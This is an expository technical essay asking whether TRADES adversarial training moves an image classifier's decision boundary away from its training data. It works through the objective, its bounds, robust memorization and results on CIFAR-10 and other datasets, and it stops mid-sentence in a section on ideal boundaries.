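# Does local robustness training such as TRADES change a classifier's decision boundary away from its training data?

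## What TRADES penalises, and what counts as away from the data

TRADES (TRadeoff-inspired Adversarial DEfense via Surrogate-loss minimization) is a method for training image classifiers so that tiny changes to a picture do not change the predicted label. Zhang, Xing and colleagues introduced it in *Theoretically Principled Trade-off between Robustness and Accuracy* (2019). It adds a penalty to the usual training loss that grows when the classifier's output varies within a small distance of a training picture. But a classifier assigns a label to every possible input, including photographs not yet taken and pixel patterns no camera would produce. Because the penalty is computed only near the training pictures, it may or may not change the labels of inputs farther away.

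### Classifiers, boundaries and balls

A classifier is a function from inputs to labels. For two classes, labelled −1 and +1, we can use a score function f that gives one real number for each input x. The sign of f(x) is the predicted label, and the absolute value of f(x) is a rough measure of confidence. With many classes, a neural network computes one number per class (a logit), predicts the class with the largest logit, and turns the logits into probabilities with the softmax function.

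The decision boundary is the set of inputs at which the predicted label changes. For two classes, it is where f(x) = 0. For more than two classes, *Does simple trump complex?* (2025) defines it as where the logit of the true class equals the highest logit among the other classes. An input's margin is its distance to the nearest point on the boundary.

An image is a point in a space with one dimension per pixel value. Images in CIFAR-10, a benchmark of small colour photographs in ten classes, have 3,072 dimensions. The ℓ∞ norm measures a change to an image by the largest change to any single pixel value, and the ℓ2 norm measures it by the ordinary length of the whole change. The ε-ball around an image contains every input within distance ε of it in the chosen norm. Work on CIFAR-10 typically uses the ℓ∞ norm with ε = 0.031, or 8/255, on a scale where pixel values run from 0 to 1. A change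 of eight brightness steps out of 255 is hard to see, but every pixel value can change by that much at once, which gives an ℓ2 length of about 1.7.

An adversarial example is an input inside an image's ε-ball that looks the same as the image to a person but gets a different label from the classifier. Ordinarily trained networks have them near almost every image. Helland and VanHoudnos (2021) attacked an ordinary CIFAR-10 network in *On the Human-Recognizability Phenomenon of Adversarially Trained Deep Image Classifiers*, and its accuracy fell quickly to zero at small perturbation sizes.

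### Splitting the robust error

Zhang and colleagues start from three error rates, all of them averages over inputs X and true labels Y drawn from the data distribution. The natural error, Nat(f), is the share of inputs that the classifier gets wrong as they stand. The robust error, Rob(f), is the share for which at least one point of the ε-ball gets a wrong label. The boundary error, Bdy(f), is the share that the classifier gets right but that have the decision boundary inside their ε-ball. The three satisfy an exact identity:

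Rob(f) = Nat(f) + Bdy(f)

The reason is short. Every ε-ball contains its own centre, so a misclassified input automatically counts towards the robust error. Any other input that counts must be right at the centre and wrong somewhere else in the ball, and then the label switches on the way. No input falls into both groups. (Clean accuracy is one minus the natural error, and robust accuracy one minus the robust error.)

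Zhang and colleagues use a toy example to show how strongly the two parts can conflict. Inputs are spread evenly over the interval from 0 to 1, and the labels alternate between stripes of width ε. The Bayes classifier, which picks the more likely label at every input, has no natural error here. But every point lies within ε of a stripe with the other label, so the classifier's robust error is 100%. A classifier that labels every input positive has no decision boundary, and its natural and robust errors are both 50%, so it is better by the robust criterion.

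The boundary error excludes inputs that the classifier already gets wrong. Zhang, Peng and Yang (2026), in *Nonparametric Classification under Adversarial Attacks*, instead use the probability that the predicted label changes anywhere in the ball around an input, whether or not the input itself is classified correctly. They prove that the robust error minus the Bayes classifier's natural error is between half and all of the sum of the excess natural error and this probability. The probability depends only on where the inputs lie and where the boundary runs, not on the true labels, and it is the quantity that the TRADES penalty approximates.

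### The objective for two classes and for many

Nobody can minimise error rates directly by gradient descent, because an error is a step function: it is 0 or 1 and has no useful slope. The standard remedy is a surrogate loss φ, a function that is large for negative arguments and small for large positive ones. The hinge loss max(0, 1 − z) is an example, and so is the logistic loss log₂(1 + e⁻ᶻ). For two classes TRADES minimises, over score functions f, the average of

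φ(f(X)·Y) + max over X′ in the ε-ball of X of φ(f(X)·f(X′)/λ)

The product f(X)·Y is positive when the classifier labels X correctly, so the first term rewards ordinary accuracy. The product f(X)·f(X′) is positive when the classifier gives X and X′ the same label, so the second term, the penalty, rewards agreement across the ball and does not depend on the true label Y.

The number λ sets the balance between accuracy and the penalty for disagreement. A very large λ shrinks the product towards zero, so the penalty is nearly constant whatever the classifier does and only accuracy matters. On the striped interval, the solution then tends to the Bayes classifier. If λ is very small, the penalty dominates and the solution tends to the "positive everywhere" classifier. Real networks can also end up giving every input the same label. Helland and VanHoudnos trained one on CIFAR-10 with a penalty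 weight of 10,000, and it labelled every input "ship".

For many classes, Zhang and colleagues replace φ with a loss L between probability vectors and move λ outside it:

L(f(X), Y) + (1/λ) · max over X′ in the ε-ball of X of L(f(X), f(X′))

In the TRADES paper, L is cross-entropy, the usual classification loss. In practice, the second term is usually the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, which measures how much one probability distribution differs from another and is zero only when the two are the same. Cross-entropy is the KL divergence plus the entropy of f(X), which measures how spread out the prediction at the clean image is. This entropy does not depend on X′, so the worst perturbation is the same for both versions, but training can adjust the network differently.

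The weight 1/λ is usually called β. *SORA* (2026), which compares fast training methods, uses the KL form with β = 6 on CIFAR-10, as Zhang and colleagues recommend. *Useful nonrobust features are ubiquitous in biomedical images* (2026) uses the same form with β = 5 and ε = 4/255, so the 2019 objective is still in use with little change.

### What the two theorems guarantee

The case for this objective over the many other penalties one could write down rests on two theorems about the two-class form. Write Nat₀ for the lowest natural error that any classifier could achieve, S(f) for the average of φ(f(X)·Y), S₀ for the lowest value of S over all functions, and P(f) for the average penalty. Theorem 3.1 states that

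Rob(f) − Nat₀ ≤ ψ⁻¹(S(f) − S₀) + P(f)

where ψ is a fixed increasing function that depends on the choice of φ. For the hinge loss, ψ(θ) is just θ.

The proof treats the two parts of the robust error separately. For the natural part, Zhang and colleagues use a result of Bartlett, Jordan and McAuliffe, which shows that a small excess loss implies a small excess natural error, at a rate described by ψ, if the surrogate is "classification-calibrated". This means that predicting the wrong sign at an input gives a strictly higher expected loss than the best achievable there, unless the two labels are equally likely.

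For the boundary part, the proof first drops the condition that the input be correctly classified, which cannot make the quantity smaller. This leaves the probability that f(X′) and f(X) have opposite signs for some X′ in the ball. Dividing the product f(X′)f(X) by a positive λ does not change its sign, and the theorem requires φ(0) ≥ 1, so φ is at least 1 wherever the signs disagree. The penalty is therefore at least as large as the probability. The argument does not depend on the shape of f or of the distribution, so the inequality holds for any f and any distribution.

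Theorem 3.2 shows that no uniformly better bound exists. For any robust-error gap between 0 and 1, some distribution, score function and λ bring the two sides of the bound arbitrarily close together. The proof uses two input points, both more likely positive than negative, and a score function that is negative everywhere. This classifier has no decision boundary, its penalty is nearly zero for small λ, and the whole gap is natural error. Robustness therefore plays no part in the example, which validly proves the worst-case statement but gives little indication of how tight the bound is for a trained network.

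Zhang and colleagues also checked the bound on networks that separate handwritten 1s from 3s, using the hinge loss and ε = 0.1. The two sides of the bound differed by 0.006 to 0.007, which they describe as very small. The difference is small in absolute terms, but the networks' robust error was only about 0.006, so the bound was roughly twice the robust error.

The theorems do not directly cover the training that people run. They concern averages over the whole distribution, and Zhang and colleagues leave the extension to finite samples to later work. The training objective also drops ψ⁻¹ for simplicity and relies on λ to make up for it.

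The proof that the penalty bounds the boundary error also does not carry over to the KL divergence, the penalty in common use. In the two-class theorem, the penalty is at least 1 whenever the labels disagree, and two-class cross-entropy has the same minimum in that case if measured in bits. KL divergence has no such minimum. If the probabilities move from 51–49 to 49–51, the label flips but the divergence is about 0.0008.

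S₀ is the lowest loss over all functions, and a given network architecture may never get near it, which would leave the bound true but loose. Mao, Mohri and Zhong (2023), in *Cross-Entropy Loss Functions*, make the general point that a guarantee over all measurable functions gives no information about learning with a restricted family, such as neural networks of one design. They prove bounds specific to the family, derive a different adversarial loss from them, and report higher robust and clean accuracy than TRADES on three image datasets.

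Minimising a surrogate loss that is an upper bound on an error does not necessarily minimise the error. In *Adversarial Surrogate Risk Bounds for Binary Classification*, Frank (2025) recalls a counterexample for objectives that compare the perturbed output with the true label using a convex loss such as the hinge. Both classes are uniformly distributed over the same ball of radius ε, and the classifier's score is 1/n everywhere except at the centre, where it is −1/n. As n grows, the surrogate loss approaches its minimum. But a permitted perturbation can move any input to the centre and flip its predicted class, so the robust error is twice that of a constant classifier. The example shows that a classifier can come close to minimising the surrogate loss and still have a badly placed boundary, although Frank considers such distributions fairly atypical and the result does not directly concern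 the TRADES sum.

### The training algorithm

One round of training has two halves: a search for the worst perturbation of each image, and an update of the network's weights.

The algorithm starts its search very close to the image, at a random point it gets by adding Gaussian noise scaled by 0.001. If it started at the image itself, it would never move, because f(x) and f(x′) coincide there, so the difference between them is at its minimum and has zero gradient. At each step, the algorithm computes how this difference changes with each pixel of x′, then moves every pixel by a fixed amount in the direction that increases the difference. If a step leaves the ε-ball, the algorithm projects the point back to the nearest place inside, which in the ℓ∞ norm means clipping each pixel to within ε of its original value. This procedure is called projected gradient descent (PGD). In their main CIFAR-10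 experiments, Zhang and colleagues use 10 steps of size 0.007 with ε = 0.031, so the steps can cover more than twice the distance from the centre of the ball to its edge.

The algorithm then updates the weights with one gradient step to reduce the full objective, averaged over a batch of 128 images. For each image, the objective is the loss on the clean image against its label, plus β times the difference between the network's outputs on the clean image and on the perturbed image just found. The next batch starts a new search against the updated network. Ordinary training has no such search, and Zhang and colleagues say that adversarial training typically takes more than ten times as much computing time.

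Ten gradient steps find a point in the 3,072-dimensional ball where the difference is large, but not the true maximum. The computed penalty therefore underestimates the penalty in the theorem, and a bound that uses it is no longer guaranteed to be an upper bound. This is one reason why researchers test trained networks with attacks that use many more steps.

The penalty needs no labels, so it can also be computed on unlabelled images, and Zhang and colleagues point out that using more of them would give a better estimate of the average. Each added image also extends the penalty to the ε-ball around it.

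### Comparison with the true label

Adversarial training in the narrower sense, the older method associated with Madry and colleagues, minimises the average of

max over X′ in the ε-ball of X of φ(f(X′)·Y)

Standard adversarial training also searches the ball around each image for a point where the classifier does badly, but it compares the output there with the true label. Its loss has no separate term for the clean image. Zhang and colleagues object that this loss, though also an upper bound on the robust error, may be a loose one and may not capture the trade-off between natural and boundary error.

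The difference is clearest at an image the network gets wrong. Suppose it confidently labels a training photograph of a cat "dog" throughout the ball. The TRADES penalty is close to zero because the output is constant, so only the clean-accuracy term pushes towards "cat". Under adversarial training, the whole loss is large and every update pushes the predictions there towards "cat". If the boundary passes near the photograph, the TRADES penalty pushes it away even when that preserves the wrong label, and the clean-accuracy term opposes this. The two methods can therefore put the boundary in different places when trained on the same data, so applying a measurement of one to the other requires some caution.

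### A smoothness penalty at the training points

For small ε the KL penalty has a simple approximate form, which Helland and VanHoudnos derive. Let δ be the perturbation. The divergence between f(x) and f(x + δ) is zero at δ = 0 and never negative, so it sits at the bottom of a bowl there and has no linear term. (The random start in the algorithm exists for the same reason.) The first term that survives is quadratic:

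KL(f(x) ‖ f(x + δ)) ≈ ½ δᵀ F δ

F is the Fisher information matrix at x, which measures how fast the predicted probabilities change as x moves in each direction. It is the sum over classes of the outer product of the log-probability's gradient with itself, weighted by each class's probability. For the worst δ in the ball, the penalty becomes βε²/2 times a squared norm of the network's Jacobian after the Jacobian is rescaled by the class probabilities. The Jacobian is the matrix of derivatives of each output with respect to each pixel.

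The two-class case makes this concrete. Let z be the difference between the two logits and p the probability of the first class. For an ℓ∞ ball the formula reduces to

penalty ≈ (βε²/2) · p(1 − p) · (sum of the absolute slopes of z over all pixels)²

To first order, the ℓ∞ distance from x to the boundary is |z| divided by that same sum of slopes. Flattening the slope at a training point while keeping z fixed therefore widens the margin there, and in this sense a smoothness penalty pushes the boundary away. *Does simple trump complex?* accordingly classes TRADES as margin maximisation. The factor p(1 − p) is 0.25 at a training image where the network is evenly split and about 0.01 at one where it is 99% sure, so the penalty on the same slope is about 25 times larger at the first image.

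Treating adversarial training the same way gives a term equal to ε times the size of the loss gradient for the true label. This term limits change in one direction of the output, while TRADES limits change in all directions. Helland and VanHoudnos call the TRADES smoothing the stronger form.

At ε = 8/255, a value people use in practice, a network trained with a version of the quadratic penalty in place of the search was more robust than an ordinary network but less robust than networks trained with the search. Its clean accuracy was lower than both. Some of the shortfall may come from the settings, which included a looser upper bound on the norm and a weight of 1, compared with 6 for the TRADES network. I think the expansion describes fairly well what kind of pressure the penalty exerts, but is a poor guide to how strong it is. The formula takes its slopes at the training points and includes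 no other inputs.

### Three ways to be away from the data

The covered region is the union of the ε-balls around all training points. It contains every input at which the training loss evaluates the classifier, but it is a tiny part of the domain. According to *On the tradeoff between robustness and geometric accuracy in adversarial training* (2026), resolving the boundary at scale ε everywhere should require enough samples for every ε-ball in the domain, a number that grows like 1/ε raised to the power of the dimension. For raw CIFAR-10 pixels at ε = 0.031, that number has more than 4,600 digits, while the training set has 50,000 images. Natural images fill only a thin part of pixel space, so this number overstates the data needed, but no training set comes close to full coverage.

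"Away from the data" can then mean at least three things, and the answer to the question may differ between them.

"Away from the training data" can mean new natural inputs. A new photograph almost always differs from each training photograph by more than 0.031 in some pixel, so it lies outside every ball. It still belongs to the data support, the set of inputs that the data distribution can produce. Clean accuracy directly reflects changes to the boundary among these inputs.

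"Away from the data" can also mean the space between the classes. As a cat photograph is gradually blended into a dog photograph, the label must switch at some point, usually at a blend that no camera would record. If the switch happens more than ε from both photographs, the penalty does not directly constrain where it happens. Margins measure changes in the position of this switch.

"Away from the data" can also mean inputs unlike any of the data, such as random noise or pictures from an unrelated dataset. The classifier labels these inputs too, and its decision boundary runs among them, but the boundary's position there doesn't affect accuracy on the original task.

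A one-dimensional example illustrates the three cases. Suppose there is a negative training point at −1 and a positive one at +1, with ε = 0.1. Ordinary training might put the boundary at 0.3 and TRADES might put it at 0. Both positions are in the gap between the two ε-balls, outside the covered region, and every point in each ball is labelled correctly either way. If the distribution produces a new natural input at 0.2, moving the boundary from 0.3 to 0 changes its label from negative to positive. The move does not affect whether the label switches again at 25, far from both training points.

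### What counts as a change

A change in the boundary here means a difference from the one produced by standard training, in which the same network is trained on the same unperturbed images without the penalty. Such a change can move the classifier's boundary closer to the true boundary between cats and dogs or further from it. Helland and VanHoudnos note that the boundary from standard training also depends on the architecture, the initial weights and the optimiser, and they gave all their networks the same random seed for the initial weights. A difference is therefore evidence of an effect only if it is larger than the difference between two standard runs.

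Finally, a classifier's confidence can change without its label changing. Multiplying every logit by ten makes all the probabilities more extreme but leaves the boundary where it was. The KL penalty responds to changes in confidence whether or not the label changes. If a perturbation takes the probabilities from 90–10 to 60–40, the label stays the same, but the divergence is about 0.23, roughly 280 times the divergence for the flip from 51–49 to 49–51. *Structured Confidence Perturbation via Fisher Geometry for Adversarial Training* (2026) uses the term "pseudo-attacks" for perturbations that preserve the order of the confidences. A network trained with TRADES can therefore give different probabilities from a standard one at a distant input while both assign it the same label, so testing whether the boundary has moved requires comparing labels.

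## Why a local penalty can leave the rest of the boundary alone

The TRADES objective does not depend on what the classifier does far from the training data, which is a reason to expect the decision boundary not to change there. This argument has three premises.

1. The training loss depends on the classifier only through its outputs in the covered region around the training points.
2. Two classifiers with the same outputs in the covered region therefore have the same loss, however much they differ elsewhere.
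3. The model class is rich enough that a classifier's outputs can change in the covered region and nowhere else.

Let s be the classifier that standard training produces, and let g be any classifier that minimises the TRADES objective. Let h be the classifier that matches g inside the covered region and s outside it. A rich enough model class contains h, and h has the same loss as g because the two agree wherever the loss evaluates them. So h also minimises the objective, and outside the covered region it labels every input as s does.

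The premise about the loss holds for the objective as Zhang and colleagues wrote it. But many training runs add weight decay, which penalises large weights. The premise then fails, because two networks that agree throughout the covered region can still have weights of different sizes, and therefore different losses.

Linear classifiers are not a rich enough model class to change the boundary only near the training data. A linear classifier's boundary is flat, so tilting it near one training image also moves it elsewhere. A large neural network is far more flexible, but it usually computes a continuous function, so its output cannot jump from g's value to s's value at the edge of a ball. The output has to change across a transition region, which can be as thin as we like if the function is steep enough there.

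The edge of a ball can also become part of the boundary. Suppose a negative training point is at −1 with ε = 0.1, and the standard boundary is at −0.95, inside the ball. If g labels the whole ball negative, h switches its label at −0.9 instead, so the boundary moves by 0.05 to the edge of the ball.

### From "need not change" to "will not change"

The argument shows that some minimiser keeps the standard boundary, but not that training finds that minimiser. The same reasoning also works for any other classifier in place of s. In the earlier example with training points at −1 and +1, a classifier can switch its label once at 0.3, once at 0, or 501 times between −0.9 and 0.9. The loss is the same in all three cases if the outputs inside the two balls are the same, so the objective doesn't favour the standard boundary.

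Standard training constrains the boundary even less than TRADES does, because its loss evaluates the classifier only at the training points. Adding the TRADES penalty changes the optimiser's steps, and each step changes weights that the network uses for every input.

A conclusion about trained networks therefore also needs the premise that, among the classifiers with low loss, training selects one that agrees with the standard classifier outside the covered region. Only analysing or measuring training can support that premise.

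### A clean classifier with patches

Li and Li (2023), in *Why Clean Generalization and Robust Overfitting Both Happen in Adversarial Training*, define a classifier of the same kind as h and conjecture that adversarial training converges to a similar one. They wanted to explain why adversarially trained networks do well on perturbed training images and clean test images but much worse on perturbed test images. In the CIFAR-10 learning curves they take from Rice and colleagues, clean test accuracy is above 80%, but robust test accuracy reaches nearly 50% at most.

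Let Bᵢ be the ε-ball around training image i, with label yᵢ equal to −1 or +1, and let 1[·] be 1 when the statement in brackets is true and 0 otherwise. The construction is

f_S(x) = f_clean(x) · (1 − 1[x is in some Bᵢ]) + Σᵢ yᵢ · 1[x is in Bᵢ]

Outside all the balls, the sum is zero and f_S equals f_clean, an ordinary accurate classifier. Inside a ball, the first term is zero and f_S returns the training label. Where the balls of two training images with the same label overlap, the sum is twice the label, which has the same sign.

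Li and Li assume that f_clean classifies all natural inputs correctly but fails on perturbed ones, and that a network of size polynomial in the input dimension D can represent it. They also assume that inputs from different classes are more than 2ε apart. Otherwise, two balls with opposite labels could overlap, and no classifier could be right in both. Under these assumptions, f_S makes no errors on clean test images or perturbed training images. It does about as badly as f_clean on perturbed test images, because hardly any of them fall inside a patch.

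A network cannot compute f_S exactly, since f_S jumps at the edges of the balls, but it can match f_S on the inputs that matter. Li and Li prove in Theorem 4.4 that this needs on the order of N·D parameters beyond those of the clean classifier, up to logarithmic factors, where N is the number of training points. This count makes sense because testing whether an input lies in one ball means comparing its D coordinates with those of the ball's centre, and there are N balls. For CIFAR-10, N·D is about 154 million.

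Li and Li's Theorem 4.7 shows that, in the worst case, a classifier that is robust on the whole distribution needs a number of parameters exponential in D, even when a small clean classifier exists and the classes are well separated. They suggest that this difference in size may push adversarial training towards patches. This is plausible, but the exponential count is for the hardest distributions, and nobody has shown that photographs are among them. Gradient descent also doesn't select solutions by their number of parameters.

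### How much room lies between the classes

*A Closer Look at Accuracy vs. Robustness* (Yang, Rashtchian and colleagues, 2020) tests the assumption that classes lie more than 2ε apart, using four real datasets: MNIST (handwritten digits), CIFAR-10, SVHN (photographed house numbers) and Restricted ImageNet (photographs from a subset of the ImageNet classes). It measures the ℓ∞ distance from every training image to the nearest training image with a different label. The last column below is the smallest of these distances minus 2ε, which is the space between the two closest balls with different labels.

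| Dataset | Usual ε | Smallest distance between classes | Space left between the balls |
|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 0.1 | 0.737 | 0.537 |
| CIFAR-10 | 0.031 | 0.212 | 0.150 |
| SVHN | 0.031 | 0.094 | 0.032 |
| Restricted ImageNet | 0.005 | 0.180 | 0.170 |

The distances from test images to differently labelled training images are slightly larger, for example 0.220 on CIFAR-10. The SVHN figure excludes three of the 73,257 training images, including a duplicate with conflicting labels. Restricted ImageNet also contains a few duplicates and very noisy images.

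Even the two closest CIFAR-10 training images with different labels have a gap of almost 5ε between their ε-balls. The boundary can run anywhere through that gap without entering either ball. On SVHN, the narrowest gap is only about ε wide.

Yang and colleagues use the separation between classes to prove that robustness need not reduce accuracy. If every pair of classes is at least 2r apart, a classifier can give each input the label of the class with the nearest possible member. An input from class A is at distance 0 from its own class and at least 2r from the others. Moving it by less than r leaves it less than r from class A and more than r from the rest, so the label stays correct. The classifier's score functions are also locally Lipschitz, meaning that they change by at most a fixed multiple of the distance moved. For two classes, the decision boundary is the set of points equally far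 from both.

The striped interval of Zhang and colleagues does not meet this separation condition, because its stripes touch. Yang and colleagues conclude that for image classification the trade-off between robustness and accuracy is "not intrinsic". They acknowledge that their theorem needs the separation to hold for every input the distribution can produce, while they measured distances only in finite datasets. Still, the test-set distances suggest that very close pairs with different labels are at least rare.

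### What robust memorization costs

A patched classifier must give the right label throughout the ε-ball of every training point. This is called robust memorization. In *The Cost of Robustness*, Kim, Moon and Yun (2025) study how many parameters a network with ReLU units (which output max(0, z)) needs for it. The number depends on the robustness ratio ρ, which is the radius of the balls divided by half the smallest distance between points with different labels. At ρ = 0 the network only has to fit the points, and as ρ approaches 1 the closest balls with different labels almost touch. With Yang and colleagues' ℓ∞ distances, ρ is about 0.27 for MNIST, 0.29 for CIFAR-10, 0.66 for SVHN and 0.06 for Restricted ImageNet.

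Kim and colleagues work mainly in the ℓ2 norm. For N points in d dimensions, they prove that the following numbers of parameters are enough, apart from logarithmic factors and the weights that any network needs to connect its input:

- √N for ρ up to 1/(5N√d), which is also what fitting the points without any robustness takes;
- N·d^(1/4)·ρ^(1/2) for ρ between 1/(5N√d) and 1/(5√d), with an arbitrarily small error;
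- N·d²·ρ⁴ for larger ρ.

The range in which robustness is free in this sense is tiny. For CIFAR-10, it ends at a ratio of about 0.00000007.

In the other direction, they prove that some datasets need at least on the order of

(ρ²·min(N, d) + 1)·d + min(1/√(1 − ρ²), √d)·√N

parameters. The first part comes from the width of the network's first layer, which must be at least ρ²·min(N − 1, d). A first layer with fewer units than the input has dimensions is blind to movement in some directions. If such a movement leads from one ball into a ball with a different label, the network gives both points the same output and gets one of them wrong. The second part comes from the VC dimension, a standard measure of how many points a model class can label in every possible way.

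At ρ = 0.3 with CIFAR-10's dimensions, and with all hidden constants set to one, the lower bound is about 850,000 parameters and the upper bound about 3.8 billion. We therefore can't tell from these bounds whether a network of practical size has enough parameters to fit the patches. Li and Li's N·D falls between the two numbers, but the counts may not be comparable, because Kim and colleagues count every entry of the weight matrices, while some earlier work counts only the nonzero ones.

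For ℓ∞ balls, Kim and colleagues show that once ρ exceeds 1/2, some datasets require a first layer at least min(N − 1, d) units wide. SVHN's ratio is 0.66, above this threshold, while CIFAR-10's is 0.29. These lower bounds apply to the hardest dataset of a given size, and photographs may be much easier.

Li and Li provide more direct evidence. They adversarially trained a WideResNet-34, a standard image network, on CIFAR-10 at four widths with ε = 8/255. As the width increased, robust accuracy on the training images rose from 64.19% to 79.82%, 97.37% and 99.57%. The widest network, ten times as wide as the narrowest, therefore appears to have memorised nearly every ball, though the attack may have missed some adversarial examples. Its robust accuracy on test images was 50.08%.

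One MNIST experiment used adversarial training with ε = 0.3 on a small convolutional network at five sizes. At the three smallest sizes, this produced a network that gives every image the same label, with a clean accuracy of 11.35%, although standard training of such small networks produces an accurate classifier. At the two largest sizes, clean accuracy was about 95% and robust training accuracy was above 99%. In the small networks, a loss computed only near the data therefore removed the decision boundary altogether. The locality argument applies only to networks that can change their output locally.

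### Which solution training selects in a solvable model

To test their conjecture about training, Li and Li use a model simple enough to analyse step by step. Each artificial image consists of several patches of d numbers. One patch carries the signal α·y·w*, where y is the label, w* is a direction common to all images and α is the signal's strength. The other patches contain random noise at right angles to w*. Li and Li compare the signal to a cat's whisker and the noise to the background of a photo.

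A perturbation may change only the signal patch, and only along w*, by at most δ. Because δ is slightly smaller than the signal strength α, the worst perturbation shrinks the signal to α − δ but cannot reverse its sign. A classifier that uses only this sign is therefore correct under every permitted perturbation, so a fully robust solution exists.

The two-layer network compares every patch with the same weight vectors, raises the results to a power q and adds them up. The training loss is a weighted average of the loss on the clean image and the loss on the worst perturbed image, both measured against the true label. Li and Li present this loss as a general form of adversarial training that includes TRADES. But TRADES compares the output on the perturbed image with the output on the clean image, so the result applies to TRADES only by analogy.

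Two quantities describe what the network has learned. U measures how strongly its weights align with the signal direction w*. Vᵢ measures how strongly they align with the noise in training image i, and is positive when that alignment supports the correct label. Up to a constant factor, the network's score for the correct label is α^q·U + Vᵢ on the clean training image and (α − δ)^q·U + Vᵢ on the perturbed one. Training goes through three stages.

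At first the signal dominates. The alignment with w* grows faster as it gets larger, until α^q·U is large enough for the network to classify clean images correctly.

Then this growth nearly stops. The clean images are now classified correctly and contribute little to the gradient. The perturbed images are still misclassified, but their signal is so weak that they barely strengthen the alignment with w*. In 100 dimensions with q = 3, their effect is roughly a thousand times weaker than that of the clean images earlier, ignoring a logarithmic factor.

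The perturbation leaves the noise patches intact, so the network can still recognise each training image by its unique noise pattern. Meanwhile, Vᵢ grows until it alone is enough to classify the perturbed training image correctly, and the training loss becomes small.

Li and Li prove in Theorem 5.9 that, with high probability, the clean test error and the robust training error both approach zero as d grows, while the robust test error is at least about one half. The network has not memorised the noise in a new image, so it relies on the signal. That signal is enough for a correct label until a perturbation shrinks it. Training could have reached the fully robust solution, but in this model it memorises the training noise instead and produces a classifier with the same error rates as f_S.

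However, the trained network's boundary differs from that of f_S, because f_S recognises a training image by its distance from the input, whereas the network recognises the image's noise at any distance. If we keep the noise of a training image with label +1 and replace its signal with a weak signal for −1, the new input is more than α from the original image and therefore outside its ball. If the new signal is weak enough, Vᵢ outweighs it and the network still predicts +1, but a classifier that relied on the signal alone would predict −1. So even in the theorem that best supports the patch picture, memorization changes predictions outside the covered region, though at inputs that the data distribution is very unlikely to produce.

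Li and Li also simulated the model with 20 training images, d = 100 and q = 3. The network correctly classified all clean and perturbed training images, 98.5% of clean test images and 17.5% of perturbed test images. These results fit the theorem, but the simulation is a weak test of which solution training tends to find, because with α = 10 and δ = 10 a perturbation can erase the signal completely. No classifier can then be robust on new images, and memorization is the only way to fit the perturbed training images.

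### Evidence from trained image networks

To see whether real networks form patches, Li and Li trained networks on MNIST with ε = 0.1 and on CIFAR-10 with ε = 8/255, again with adversarial training. They then searched balls of various radii around the training images for the loss's steepest slope and largest increase. The loss was flat up to the radius used in training and very steep beyond it. During training on CIFAR-10, the loss became flatter inside the training radius around training images but steeper inside the same radius around test images.

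A patched classifier would also show this pattern, which is the paper's best evidence for patches in real networks. But a steep loss just outside a ball doesn't mean the label there is the one standard training would give, and these measurements don't compare labels with a standard network's.

Li and Li use a bound to connect the pattern to robust overfitting. Robust test loss exceeds robust training loss by at most a constant times N^(−1/(D+2)) times the steepest slope of the loss near an unseen input, averaged over such inputs. Here N is the number of training examples and D is the input dimension. For CIFAR-10, N^(−1/(D+2)) is about 0.996, so in practice the bound is small only if the loss is flat around images the network has not seen.

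Yang and colleagues' experiments allow a more direct check. If TRADES only patched a standard classifier inside the covered region, the result would behave like the standard network on test images, nearly all of which lie outside that region. They trained both kinds of network on CIFAR-10 and measured clean accuracy, robust accuracy under a ten-step PGD attack, and local smoothness on the test images. To measure smoothness, they searched each test image's ε-ball for the largest change in output per unit of change in the input, then averaged over images, so a lower number means a smoother classifier.

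| CIFAR-10 test images | Clean accuracy | Robust accuracy | Largest change per unit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard training | 93.81% | 0.00% | 425.71 |
| TRADES, β = 1 | 84.96% | 43.66% | 28.01 |
| TRADES, β = 3 | 85.55% | 46.63% | 22.42 |
| TRADES, β = 6 | 84.46% | 48.58% | 13.05 |

All three columns contradict the patch picture if we take it literally. With β = 6, clean accuracy falls by 9.35 percentage points, so the two networks must label at least that share of the test images differently. Two standard runs with different random seeds also disagree on some images, but their accuracies don't usually differ by nine points. The attack succeeded on every test image that the standard network classified correctly, so the boundary ran through the ε-ball around each of those images. With TRADES, the attack failed on almost half of the test images. A stronger attack would lower that figure somewhat,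 but it would be zero if TRADES had changed the boundary only in patches around training images. The classifier also became about 33 times smoother around images outside its training set.

The idea that TRADES changes the boundary only in patches around its training images is partly right, because its effect is much stronger there. On CIFAR-10 with β = 6, robust accuracy was 42.65 points higher on the training images than on the test images. Some of the effect is therefore specific to the training set, though some also carries over to new photographs.

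On MNIST, the effect of TRADES on clean accuracy depends on network size. In the smaller of two networks, TRADES with β = 6 lowered clean accuracy from 99.20% to 97.54%. In the larger one, TRADES reached 99.59% clean accuracy, compared with 99.51% for standard training, and raised robust accuracy from 86.01% to 98.73%. So the boundary can move away from unseen images without a visible drop in clean accuracy.

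### Why the accuracy loss is not forced

Restricted ImageNet has by far the most space between classes relative to ε, yet TRADES with β = 6 lowered clean accuracy there from 93.47% to 88.92%, so a lack of space doesn't explain the drop. Yang and colleagues attribute the loss to the training methods, which either fail to make the classifier smooth enough or generalise poorly from training images to test images. TRADES does make the classifier smooth enough, but on CIFAR-10 with β = 6, its clean accuracy was 14.47 points lower on test images than on training images, compared with 6.19 points for standard training.

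They then added dropout, which randomly switches off units during training and often improves generalisation. Dropout adds no training inputs, so the penalty still covers the same region. On SVHN, dropout raised the clean accuracy of TRADES with β = 3 from 91.85% to 94.10% and its robust accuracy from 54.37% to 62.41%. On CIFAR-10, clean accuracy rose only from 85.55% to 86.43%, while standard training with dropout still reached 93.87%. Behaviour on unseen images therefore depends on how the model is trained as well as on where the penalty applies, but dropout alone recovers only a small part of the clean accuracy lost on CIFAR-10.

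I think Yang and colleagues showed that the data do not force the trade-off. That doesn't mean a better training method could remove it, because a robust classifier can exist even when no method can learn it from examples. *Intriguing Properties of Robust Classification* (2024) proves this for a constructed family of distributions. In each distribution, one fragile coordinate has the same sign as the label, so a linear classifier can learn to be 100% accurate on clean inputs. The signs of the other coordinates survive perturbations and also determine the label, but the rule linking them to the label differs between distributions. A classifier that uses the right rule is perfectly robust. But averaged over the family, every learning algorithm has a robust accuracy below 51%, when guessing between the two classes would give 50%.

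## Where the ideal boundary goes when the data distribution is known

Suppose we know the whole data distribution and can choose any classifier, so that neither finite samples nor the limits of networks matter. The ideal result of standard training is then the Bayes classifier, whose boundary runs where the two classes are equally likely. The boundary that minimises robust error can lie elsewhere, and any distance between the two comes from the robustness objective.

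### One boundary on a line

Let each input be a single number. Let ρ0(x) and ρ1(x) be the densities of class 0 and class 1, each multiplied by that class's share of the data. The classifier predicts class 0 to the left of b and class 1 to the right. An attacker who can move every input by ε causes an error at each class 0 input to the right of b − ε and each class 1 input to the left of b + ε, so

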